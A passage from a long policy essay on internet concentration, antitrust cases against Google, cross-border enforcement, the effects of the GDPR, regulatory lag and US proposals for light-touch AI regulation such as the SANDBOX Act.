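| After 5 months | 73%, worth 2.5 | 27%, worth 1.5 |
| After 10 months | 84%, worth 2.7 | 16%, worth 1.3 |
| If the two interoperate | worth 3 | worth 3 |

The smaller network has the same features as its rival but still loses most of its users. If the two networks interoperate, so that a user of either can reach everyone, each is worth 3 and nobody has a reason to switch.

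The formula also shows why cheap entry didn't keep power spread out. At the start, the smaller network could have won people over by raising the value of its features from 1 to a little over 1.2. After ten months, it would have needed about 2.4. A newcomer with no users, facing a rival that has everyone, would have to be more than three times as good. If the networks interoperate, a newcomer only needs to be slightly better.

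The leader therefore has a good reason to refuse to interoperate. In July 1999 Microsoft released a chat program whose users could also write to people on AOL Instant Messenger, then the most popular service. AOL blocked it. Microsoft got around the block, AOL blocked it again, and after some months Microsoft gave up. The networks that adopted TCP/IP had no such reason to refuse, because none was close to winning every user.

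The model leaves out a lot. People care more about reaching particular friends than about a network's total share, which is how Facebook could start at one university in 2004 while MySpace was growing. Many people use several networks at once, which weakens the pull of the largest. A growing market brings in new users who haven't chosen yet. Size can also make a network worse by attracting spammers or users' parents. The monthly tenth is an assumption that affects how fast the smaller network shrinks, but not whether it shrinks. The model also assumes interoperability has no drawbacks, although it makes a service harder to change and lets in spam from other services.

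Direct evidence suggests that network effects weaken the exit claim. In 2023 the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. On average they wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram if everyone else stayed. But they would have paid $28 and $10, respectively, to have everyone leave, themselves included. If users stay only because others do, a company can't learn from departures that they are unhappy.

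### Data and computing

Search engines learn from their users' clicks rather than connecting users to one another, so they don't have network effects of this simple kind. If people who search for a small town's bus timetable keep skipping the first result and choosing the fourth, the engine can move the fourth result up. An engine that receives the query once a year learns almost nothing from it.

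In the government's search case against Google, federal judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. In one comparison of 3.7 million distinct search phrases, 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Microsoft's Bing.

Large platforms also benefit from ordinary economies of scale in computing. A search engine has to copy and index the web before it can answer its first query, and that costs roughly the same for a thousand users as for a billion. Large data centers similarly spread the cost of buildings, chips and engineers over more customers.

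### Defaults and bundling

Changing a browser's search engine takes less than a minute, so the exit claim should work well for search. But Google evidently didn't rely on people staying by choice. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and other companies, mainly to be the default search engine. Phone makers that wanted its app store also had to install its search and browser apps.

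The effect of defaults is hard to measure from market shares alone. Bing handles about 80% of searches on Microsoft's browser, where it is the default, but people who dislike Bing may have installed a different browser.

The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment on American desktop users, published in 2025. When they made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, 33% of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterward. Many people whose default the researchers changed to Bing never changed it back. So most users were free to leave, with no hidden difficulty holding them back. They misjudged how good the alternative was or didn't think about it. This weakens the exit claim, which depends on users noticing how good the alternatives are.

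### The cost of fighting spam alone

Spam drove some Usenet regulars to invitation-only mailing lists, while most email users moved to large providers. A spam filter is expensive to build but cheap to extend to another mailbox. If it costs $2 million a year, a provider with 1,000 users pays $2,000 per user, and one with a billion users pays a fifth of a cent. The large provider's filter is also better, because the same fraudulent message arrives in thousands of its mailboxes within minutes, which makes the fraud easier to detect.

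Small providers also have to convince the large ones that they aren't spammers. Carlos Fenollosa, an engineer who had run his own mail server since 1999, gave up in 2022 because the big providers kept rejecting his messages or hiding them in spam folders. Nobody had changed SMTP, and he was still free to run a server, but he couldn't rely on it to reach people.

Websites face a similar problem when attackers flood them with traffic. Few can absorb a large attack alone, so many route their visitors through a company such as Cloudflare.

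### How concentrated is it?

Search is the most concentrated. Google's yearly share has stayed between 89.81% and 92.63% since 2010, according to MPGOne's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026), which averages monthly figures from StatCounter, a web analytics company. StatCounter counts the visits that search engines send to websites using its tracker. Google's share was 91.05% in October 2026, according to Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026).

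Cloudflare's *Search Engine Referral Report for 2025 Q4* describes a similar method, which counts clicks from search engines to sites on Cloudflare's network. The method assumes that people click equally often on every search engine. Using Cloudflare's data, the data company TechnologyChecker reports that Google accounted for 87.63% of search referrals in May 2026 and all AI chatbots together for 0.29%.

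The chatbot figure understates competition, because a chatbot that fully answers a question doesn't send the user to another site. Many Google searches also end without a click. A panel that tracks people's visits avoids some of this problem, and PPC Land reports that AI tools still received under 2% of visits in one such panel in early 2026.

Web traffic as a whole is less concentrated. *The Web unpacked* (2024) estimates that about half of it goes to some 3,000 sites. The top 116 domains get about a third of all traffic. Of these, 67 are platforms, which mostly don't make their own content. They get over 80% of that third, which by this estimate is more than a quarter of all web traffic.

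Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud hosting, which is computing rented from someone else's data center, in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon received 26% of that, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). The three companies' combined share grew about a percentage point a year until it reached 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). It has since fallen to about 61%, and Amazon's share fell three points in a year. These figures exclude the computers that companies run for themselves, which handled as much work as the cloud did in 2025, according to TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*.

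Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. US merger guidelines treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Google's share of search alone contributes more than 8,000. The cloud shares Haranas reports give a score of roughly 1,350. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) applies the index to servers that connect AI agents to tools.

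Web hosting is concentrated enough that one company's decision can affect millions of sites. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (2021) found that five large American companies hosted more than a third of 150 million domains. A single policy change at Cloudflare had moved about 17 million domains to Google, making Google the largest host. Name servers are also concentrated. *Traffic Centralization and Digital Sovereignty* (2023) found that ten of about 3,000 providers handled 30% of a million popular domains.

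The email figures are older. *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020) found that about 24% of the domains it studied sent at least some of their mail to Google or Microsoft. This figure understates concentration because it counts a one-person domain the same as gmail.com. *Dead Letters to Alice* (2016) studied users of PGP, a system for encrypting messages, and found that Google, Microsoft or the German company United Internet handled at least 46% of their working addresses. PGP users care more than most people about who reads their mail, so the share among everyone else was probably higher.

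### Platforms as rule-makers

In 1994 Johnson expected each system operator to set rules for a modest number of users, who could choose another operator, but Facebook sets rules for billions. It came close to trying his idea of consulting users first. After a protest over its terms in 2009, it promised to put major changes to a vote, which would bind the company if 30% of active users took part. In November 2012 it proposed to end the votes. About 669,000 people voted on that proposal in December, and 88% opposed it. Turnout was far below the 30% threshold, which was by then some 300 million people, so the result wasn't binding and Facebook stopped holding votes.

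Since 2020, users have been able to appeal Facebook's decisions about posts to an Oversight Board, which the company funds through a trust. The board can order Facebook to restore a post, but it can only recommend changes to the rules, and users don't elect the people who write them. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's owner, loosened its rules on hate speech, and the board later criticized Meta for acting hastily.

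American law protects this arrangement. The First Amendment restricts censorship by the government, not by private companies. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting what large platforms could remove. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent both laws back to lower courts and indicated that a platform's choices about what to show are protected speech.

Apple's rules go further, because they govern what people can install on a device they own. In most countries, apps reach an iPhone only through Apple's App Store, which takes up to 30% of what customers pay for digital goods inside an app. In August 2020 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, added its own way to pay, and Apple removed the game within hours. Epic sued and lost most of its claims. But in 2021 the judge ordered Apple to let apps point customers to other ways of paying, and in 2025 she held Apple in contempt for getting around her order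 by charging a new commission of up to 27%. Epic was free to leave the App Store, but leaving meant losing its customers on iPhones.

Platforms can also impose rules that legislators won't. Congress never passed the general online privacy law that the FTC wanted, but in April 2021 Apple began to require apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in 2022, which suggests the rule had far more effect than any privacy seal. But Apple also sells advertising, and in 2025 French regulators fined it €150 million over how it applied the rule to others.

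Infrastructure companies sometimes make rules too. In August 2017 Cloudflare stopped protecting a neo-Nazi website, the Daily Stormer. Matthew Prince, its chief executive, told his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to throw the site off the internet, and that nobody should have that power. Lessig had made a similar complaint about the volunteers who ran email blackhole lists. Email providers could choose whether to use those lists, but a site that needs Cloudflare or one of its few rivals to survive attacks has much less choice.

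### The cases against Google

The US government sued Google over search in 2020 and over advertising technology in 2023. The courts found that Google had broken the law in both cases, but neither judge broke up the company.

In the search case, Judge Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had kept its monopoly illegally, largely through its payments for default placement. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, but he refused in September 2025. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals, but he let it keep paying to be the default. He thought that banning the payments would hurt the companies that received them, and that AI chatbots were bringing new competition.

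Allcott and colleagues' results suggest this was backwards. They estimated that giving Microsoft Google's click data would raise Bing's share only slightly, while changing defaults had a lasting effect. Both sides have appealed. Federal enforcers want the judges to reverse the decision on payments (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). The states that joined the case argue that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies that it won by being better and that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)).

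In the moment before a newspaper's web page loads, its ad server picks an advertisement for each empty space, sometimes by offering the space on an exchange where advertisers' software bids for it. Google owned the leading ad server, DFP; a leading exchange, AdX; and AdWords, the tool that many small advertisers use to buy ads. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in the advertising case that Google had illegally tied DFP to AdX. Few newspapers could afford to switch to a rival's ad server, because they would lose real-time bids from AdX and, with them, much of the demand from AdWords' advertisers.

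The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell both AdX and DFP. On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema refused, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed," according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports her reasons, which were that a sale would be too complex, no buyer was lined up, and conduct orders could achieve the same thing. Brinkema also thought that AI might disrupt this kind of advertising.

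She ordered interoperability instead, in much the same sense as in the worked example. According to the Department of Justice (2026), AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers, and both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, an open-source bidding system. A newspaper should then be able to leave DFP without losing Google's advertisers. The order lasts six years, not the fifteen the plaintiffs requested.

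Whether the court's order works depends on enforcement. Government lawyers had warned that if Google kept the whole system, it could adjust its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Montoya adds that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair policy with another. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will have to spot any repeat. The European Commission concluded that only a partial sale would fix the same conduct, according to Constantin's *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (2026). Google argued that a breakup would endanger a system that handles 55 million requests a second and helps pay for free services. It is appealing the ruling, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

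The government has also failed to break up Meta. In November 2025 a judge rejected the FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, finding that Meta faced real competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts this as the government's third defeat in three attempts to break up a large technology company, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

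### Security, free services and fallen leaders

Defenders of the large platforms point out that users got something in return. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google and Yahoo's 2024 rules for bulk senders got more email authenticated within months, after years of voluntary adoption had fallen short, and Google says unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 65%. Apple says it rejected more than 1.9 million app submissions in 2024. These are the companies' own figures, but the mechanism is believable because it also worked against careless certificate authorities.

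Concentration also lets one fault disrupt many services at once. In October 2025 a fault in one of Amazon's data center regions took down Snapchat, Fortnite and many other services for hours. A thousand separate hosts would have had more failures in total, but they wouldn't all have failed at the same time.

In a 2019 study, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the median American would want $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, but people would get most of that value from five competing engines too. Allcott and colleagues estimated that fixing users' mistaken beliefs and inattention would be worth only about $6 a year to each of them. That small figure is a good argument against treating Google's dominance as a disaster for people who search. It doesn't count what newspapers lost by paying too much to sell their advertising, or what users lost if a better search engine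 was never built.

Some leading platforms have lost their position. Yahoo led search in the early 2000s, according to the software review site Tooltester, and AltaVista lost to Google before that. News Corporation bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold MySpace for about $35 million six years later. These examples mostly come from a young market, where the leaders were still close to their rivals and millions of people had yet to choose a service. By contrast, Google has held about 90% of search for sixteen years.

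TikTok is the best recent counterexample. It grew quickly from 2018, although people's friends were already on Facebook and Instagram, because it showed videos by strangers and so didn't need those friends to join. A network effect that protects a leader from similar services can therefore fail to protect it from a different kind of service. TikTok's growth supports the view that dominance is temporary, but it gives much weaker support to the dispersion and exit claims, because people who left Facebook for TikTok came under another company's rules and had no more say in them than they had in Facebook's.

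## 2000 to 2026: how regulation came, and how long it took

People unhappy with Facebook can't do much by leaving, and they can't vote out its rule-makers, but they can ask their government to step in. According to the enforcement claim of the 1990s, governments that tried would fail, because a website can operate from anywhere and laws mostly stop at borders. A Paris court tested that claim in 2000.

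### The French case against Yahoo

Yahoo, then one of the most visited sites on the web, ran an auction service from computers in California, and some sellers used it to offer Nazi memorabilia. French criminal law forbids displaying such objects, and anyone in France could open the page. Two French groups, one campaigning against racism and the other representing Jewish students, sued. In May 2000 Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to block access to the auctions from France.

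Yahoo's defense resembled Johnson and Post's 1996 argument. Yahoo said that its computers were in the United States, that it ran the site mainly for Americans, and that the First Amendment would stop any American court from enforcing the order. It also said it had no technical means of keeping French visitors out. Gomez asked three experts about that last claim, including Vinton Cerf, who had helped design TCP/IP.

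The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) shows how the experts estimated the share of French visitors Yahoo could identify. Each visitor's computer sends an IP address, usually from a block held by the visitor's internet provider. The French providers' association said that about 79% of its members' connections had recognizably French addresses, and its members served 87% of home users. Multiplying the two gives about 70%. AOL accounted for many of the misses because its French customers appeared to be in Virginia. The experts thought Yahoo could filter out nearly 90% of French visitors if it also asked visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality.

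Cerf had doubts about asking users, because they could lie and many would find the question intrusive. He also wondered why users all over the world should have to answer it because of a French order.

Gomez was more impressed that Yahoo already showed French visitors advertisements in French, so it evidently had a way to recognize them. It could also check where a buyer wanted an item delivered. On November 20 he gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,000) for each day it had not complied.

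In January 2001 Yahoo announced that it would ban most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, saying the decision was its own. It had also asked a federal court in California to declare the French order unenforceable, and the court did so that November. Internet Library, a digest of internet cases, notes that the court held that comity, on which Johnson and Post had relied, did not justify enforcing the order. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit threw out the California ruling, though its judges disagreed on why. The French groups had never tried to collect the money in America.

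Yahoo was therefore right that the order had no force in California, but it removed the auctions anyway. Outsiders cannot be sure why, but Yahoo had a French subsidiary with staff and property that a French court could reach, the kind of leverage Goldsmith had described in 1998.

### Acting through whatever is local

Goldsmith and Tim Wu, another law professor, collected many more cases of such leverage in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*

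Online casinos had moved to Caribbean islands, out of reach of American prosecutors, but their customers still paid by credit card. In 2002 New York's attorney general persuaded Citibank to block those payments, and in 2006 Congress required banks and card companies to block payments to illegal gambling sites.

Thousands of computers sent spam, but it had a similar weak point because very few banks were willing to process the sales. Kirill Levchenko and colleagues (2011) followed the links in spam messages, bought some of the goods, and found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, software and fake luxury products in their study.

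Governments also enforce rules through internet providers. British courts have ordered providers to block piracy sites since 2011, and China filters traffic where it enters the country. Location filtering, which the French experts estimated was 70% accurate in 2000, improved because companies wanted it, as Lessig had predicted. Streaming services need it because they hold some film rights in only certain countries, and advertisers pay more to reach people nearby.

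In 2000 a company called HavenCo began renting out servers to people who wanted to escape other countries' laws. It kept the servers on Sealand, an old sea fort off the English coast whose owners call it an independent country. HavenCo attracted few customers. Moving a server there generally left its owner, users and bank accounts within reach of other countries' laws.

### Where enforcement still fails

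Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the web to build a search engine for faces. Between 2022 and 2024, privacy regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total. Clearview had no office in Europe and sold mainly to American police forces, and by late 2025 it had apparently paid nothing. Similarly, the message board 4chan refused to pay the £20,000 that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined it in October 2025 for ignoring requests for information, and it sued Ofcom in Washington.

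Criminals are even harder to reach. Ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's files and demand money, often work from countries that won't extradite them. In 2024, Americans told the FBI they had lost $16.6 billion to internet crime. The book's critics also had a point. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, called its triumphalism premature.

The enforcement claim is therefore false for companies that want customers, staff or bank accounts in a country, and partly true for everyone else. The large makers of AI agents are in Yahoo's position, because they sell subscriptions worldwide. Someone who runs an agent on a downloaded model and a rented computer is closer to a spammer, though that person still has to pay for the rental.

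### What the laws require, and what happened first

Congress regulated spam with the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which lets companies email strangers if they include a postal address, don't disguise who is sending the message or what it is about, and stop within ten business days when someone opts out. The EU had decided in 2002 to require marketers in most cases to get consent first. California had passed a consent rule too, but CAN-SPAM preempted it before it took effect.

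Honest marketers complied, but most spammers were already breaking fraud laws and hiding their identities, so another law made little difference to them. By 2009 spam made up more than four-fifths of email, according to the security company MessageLabs. Congress had also asked the FTC to consider a "do not email" list like the one for telephone sales, but the FTC advised against it because spammers would use it to find addresses.

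The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. Many services found it simpler to ban younger children. In a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues, 55% of American parents of 12-year-olds said their child was on Facebook, and most of those parents had helped create the account. Even so, Google paid $170 million in 2019 to settle charges that YouTube had collected children's data without parental consent.

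The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that processes the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to process the data, and people can see, correct, delete and move their data. Fines can reach 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. By April 2022, European authorities had issued 1,054 fines totalling more than €1.6 billion (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*).

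The GDPR reduced tracking less than one would expect from the fines. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that a week after the rules took effect in May 2018, websites with European visitors used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, many of which track people, but that the number had recovered by the end of the year. Google's position among those suppliers also grew stronger, probably because websites dropped small suppliers first.

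The Digital Services Act, one of two platform laws the EU adopted in 2022, keeps the EU's complaint rule for illegal content and requires platforms to explain why they removed a post and let the user appeal. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, reduce them and pay for outside audits. In December 2025 the European Commission issued the first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for violations that included misleading "verified" badges and denying data to researchers.

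The Digital Markets Act targets gatekeepers, the companies that others must go through to reach users. It sets their obligations in advance, whereas an antitrust case determines years later whether they broke the law. Apple, for example, must allow other app stores on iPhones, and WhatsApp must connect with rival messaging services that request it. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. But an order to interoperate evidently doesn't undo a network effect by itself. By the end of 2025, Meta had announced WhatsApp links with only two small services, and Apple had withheld some new iPhone features from Europeans, blaming the law.

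Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to assess and reduce risks from illegal content and, if children use them, from harmful content. Since July 2025, sites that allow pornography or material promoting suicide or self-harm have had to check users' ages. Visits to Pornhub from Britain fell by nearly half within two weeks, according to the analytics company Similarweb. But Proton, which sells software that makes a connection appear to come from another country, reported a 1,400% jump in sign-ups, and people who use such software are not counted as British visitors. Some small services closed, including a forum for hamster owners that directed its members to Instagram.

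Australia went furthest, requiring large social media platforms since December 10, 2025 to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January 2026, the platforms had shut or restricted 4.7 million accounts, almost two for every Australian aged 8 to 15. This is good evidence that the companies obeyed, but it gives only a weak indication of how many children stopped using social media, since many had several accounts and could open new ones.

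### How long it took

In the table, the starting year is the first in which an official report or finding, or an incident that made national news, showed the harm happening. Predictions don't count. The end year is when the first US federal or EU-wide rule aimed at that harm began to bind companies. General laws against fraud or monopoly don't count.

| Harm | First public evidence | First binding rule | Gap |
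|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1994: Canter and Siegel's advertisement | 2003: EU consent rule (US law: 2004) | 9 years |
| Commercial tracking | 1998: FTC survey of websites | 2003: EU right to refuse cookies; 2018: GDPR | 5 years, or 20 to the GDPR |
| Children's data | 1998: FTC survey of children's sites | 2000: COPPA | 2 years |
| Children's safety on social media | 2008: the Byron Review, a British government report | 2023: Digital Services Act, largest platforms only | 15 years |
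| Gatekeeper power | 2017: European Commission's first decision against Google | 2024: Digital Markets Act | 7 years |

Other start and end years are defensible and would change the gaps. The Commission began investigating Google in 2010, and starting there would make the last gap 14 years. An EU rule protecting children on video platforms took effect in 2020, and a looser test that counted it would shorten the social media gap to 12 years. The tracking gap depends on whether the cookie rule counts, which is debatable because websites largely complied by adding a line to their privacy policies.

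COPPA was fast because it was narrow and hardly anyone wanted to defend collecting young children's data without their parents' knowledge. The GDPR threatened an advertising business that was already huge. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, members of the European Parliament put forward almost 4,000 amendments, and companies did not have to comply until May 2018. The Digital Markets Act was faster but still took 39 months from proposal to binding duties.

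### The pace of agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often AI agents finish the company's own research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they succeeded 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, while the quickest law in the table took two years from proposal to entry into force and the Digital Markets Act took more than three.

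The comparison is rough, because a research task at OpenAI is very different from booking a hotel and progress is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents are good at monitoring the training of new models but succeed only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Still, a law written around what agents could do in March 2026 would have been out of date by October.

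This supports the White House's 1997 warning that technology can outrun a rule before the rule takes effect. But it is also a reason not to wait for proof of harm, because legislating takes years and starts only after the proof arrives. A government can avoid some of these problems by requiring a result and letting companies choose how to achieve it. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), from a Brussels research center, finds that this combination is the friendliest to innovation. It also warns that very weak rules can impose costs without changing behavior, which fairly describes CAN-SPAM.

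Governments can act faster with powers they already have. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and lifted the restriction within weeks. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that such improvised measures pile up like shortcuts in software. They trace part of the problem to Washington's failure to deal with the internet's data collection and market concentration, which AI companies now build on.

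### What the GDPR did to apps and start-ups

The GDPR provides a test of the claim that light regulation brings growth, because it imposed strict rules on a fast-growing industry on a known date.

Janßen and colleagues start from the fact that nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed. For example, a developer would build an app that costs €10,000 if they expected it to earn €11,000. If the GDPR added €1,000 in legal costs and cut expected advertising income by €1,000, they would not build it. Most of the apps abandoned for this reason would have failed anyway, but a few would have been hits.

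"GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much. The paper estimated, using a model of how people choose apps, that the long-run loss to users would be 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

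Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had been removing apps from its own store. Google announced minimum technical standards for apps in December 2017 and later removed those that fell short. More than a month before the GDPR took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared in a single day. Apple had always pruned its store and saw no comparable drop. Its app count fell by about 8% before the GDPR and 10% in the quarters after it.

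This is a strong objection to the figure for departures, because a European privacy law should have affected both stores. It is less complete for new arrivals. The Oxford researchers suggest that stricter reviews and changes to Google's search also kept apps out, but those changes can't explain what developers reported. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The real effect is probably well above zero and well below a third.

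The evidence on investment is better because it has a comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture capital deals in the EU with those elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was about 30% for companies under three years old and 31% for those that depend most on data, as we would expect if the law caused it.

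The investment data end 11 months after the GDPR took effect, and the drop was larger in the first six months, so some of it may have come from uncertainty that later faded. An unrelated boom in American investment could also have produced a relative fall, though the comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. Neither the app study nor the investment study estimates the value of the privacy that Europeans gained. The growth claim has decent support, in that strict rules seem to discourage small new companies, at least at first.

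### Why the United States pulled ahead

People who make the growth claim usually also credit light rules for America's lead over Europe. Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, is useful here because Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, is a critic of heavy regulation. EU workers produced 95% as much per hour as Americans in 1995 and now produce less than 80%. Draghi attributes most of the divergence to Europe's failure to make the most of the internet. Excluding the technology sector, productivity grew at about the same rate in the two economies over the past twenty years.

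The timing makes it hard to blame the GDPR for the gap, which began to open more than twenty years before the regulation took effect. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. Europe had a data protection directive from 1995, but it wasn't backed by fines like the GDPR's.

Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, offers four other explanations. European companies face a patchwork of national markets, investors have less capital to offer them, bankruptcy laws punish failure, and immigration policy does little to attract foreign talent. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* adds that European start-ups rely heavily on banks, which avoid risk, and that founders who fail face laws that favor their creditors. Borowiecki, for the OECD, also cites the unfinished single market and the reliance on national banks for finance.

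Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, defends European regulation in general, but Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that critics can answer each of the claims about innovation. Draghi, one of those critics, complains that the EU's approach to technology companies "hampers innovation" (quoted in Collison, *Draghi on Europe*). According to geopolitique.eu's *Draghi's Report* (2024), "inconsistent and restrictive regulations" hinder European companies at every stage of growth, and close to 30% of the European start-ups that came to be worth over $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021.

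However, inconsistent rules and restrictive rules need different remedies. A start-up that has to satisfy 27 countries' regulators might be better off with one strict law than with 27 mild ones. The EU adopted the GDPR partly for this reason, although national authorities still interpret it differently.

Britain helps separate the two explanations because it has both the GDPR and Europe's largest venture capital industry. It applied the GDPR from 2018 and kept its own version after leaving the EU. Bradford counts 14 European companies among the world's 100 most valuable private start-ups in January 2024. Six were British, about five times as many per person as in the EU. This favors capital over privacy law as an explanation, though six companies are a small sample.

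The EU and the US also fund public research differently. Governments in the EU spend about as much on research and innovation as the US does as a share of GDP, but only a tenth of it goes through the EU itself. The EU's main fund for radically new technologies had €256 million in 2024. DARPA, the US military research agency that paid for the development of TCP/IP, had $4.1 billion.

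## 2023 to 2026: the innovation-first case for AI agents

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the government to treat AI as it treated the early internet. The committee's *We Must Do Both* quotes his argument that Bill Clinton took a "light touch" with the internet while Europe chose a "heavy-handed prior approval" system. Cruz thinks this difference explains much of the economic gap between America and Europe. He says the two economies were about the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50% larger.

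Those figures are roughly right, but they are weak evidence about internet rules. The US population has grown by about 30% since 1993 and the EU's by about 6%, which accounts for roughly half of the gap. Cruz credits shale oil and gas as well as technology. The EU also did not require prior approval for online services, and its main law on them, from 2000, forbids member states to require it.

Other parts of the history also fit Cruz's account badly. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, points out that Clinton's government sued Microsoft under antitrust law and passed a children's privacy act, and that most of the EU's big technology laws came after the American giants were dominant. Kraus also cites some evidence in Cruz's favor. In a 2025 survey for a trade association, 59% of small European companies developing AI said regulation had delayed their products,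 compared with 44% of American ones.

Cruz supports some rules. He and Senator Amy Klobuchar wrote the Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove intimate images, including AI fakes, after a victim complains. He also wants to ban children under 13 from social media, after about 15 years of lighter rules. So he favors light rules first and stricter ones once the harm is obvious, which is the innovation-first view in practice.

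### The SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Cruz released a "light-touch" framework for AI and the SANDBOX Act, a first bill to carry it out. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try something new under relaxed rules while officials watch. Britain set one up for financial technology in 2016, and more than fifty countries have copied the idea, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*.

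Suppose a bank wants an AI system to decide loan applications but can't fully explain the system's decisions. Lenders have to tell rejected applicants why, and the US Chamber of Commerce has asked the government to relax that rule. Under the bill, the bank would apply for a waiver and describe how it would reduce the foreseeable risks. The agency in charge of the rule would decide whether to grant it.

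If the agency refused, the bank could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would make the final decision. A waiver would last up to two years, and the bank could renew it four times, for a total of up to ten years. Each year the White House office would send Congress a list of rules to change permanently, and Congress could adopt the changes by simple majorities.

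The bill has limits that its critics tend not to mention. Kraus explains that it would let the government waive regulations, but not statutes, state laws or people's right to sue. The bank would still owe rejected customers an explanation, because Congress wrote the duty to give reasons into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself.

A sandbox is a better idea than repealing rules, because it should produce evidence about how much of a burden each rule is and what goes wrong without it. But the evidence would come from companies that chose to apply, and the office that makes the final decision has little experience of lending, medicine or transport. A sandbox also works only where there is a rule to waive, and many of the problems with AI agents, such as the hoarding of restaurant reservations, involve no such rule.

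### The White House's plans

The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan, came out in July, two months before Cruz's framework. It proposes more than 90 actions, including sandboxes. It tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding, so a state with strict rules might get less. It also calls for research into how AI models work and for testing the strongest ones for national security risks, so it is not purely deregulatory.

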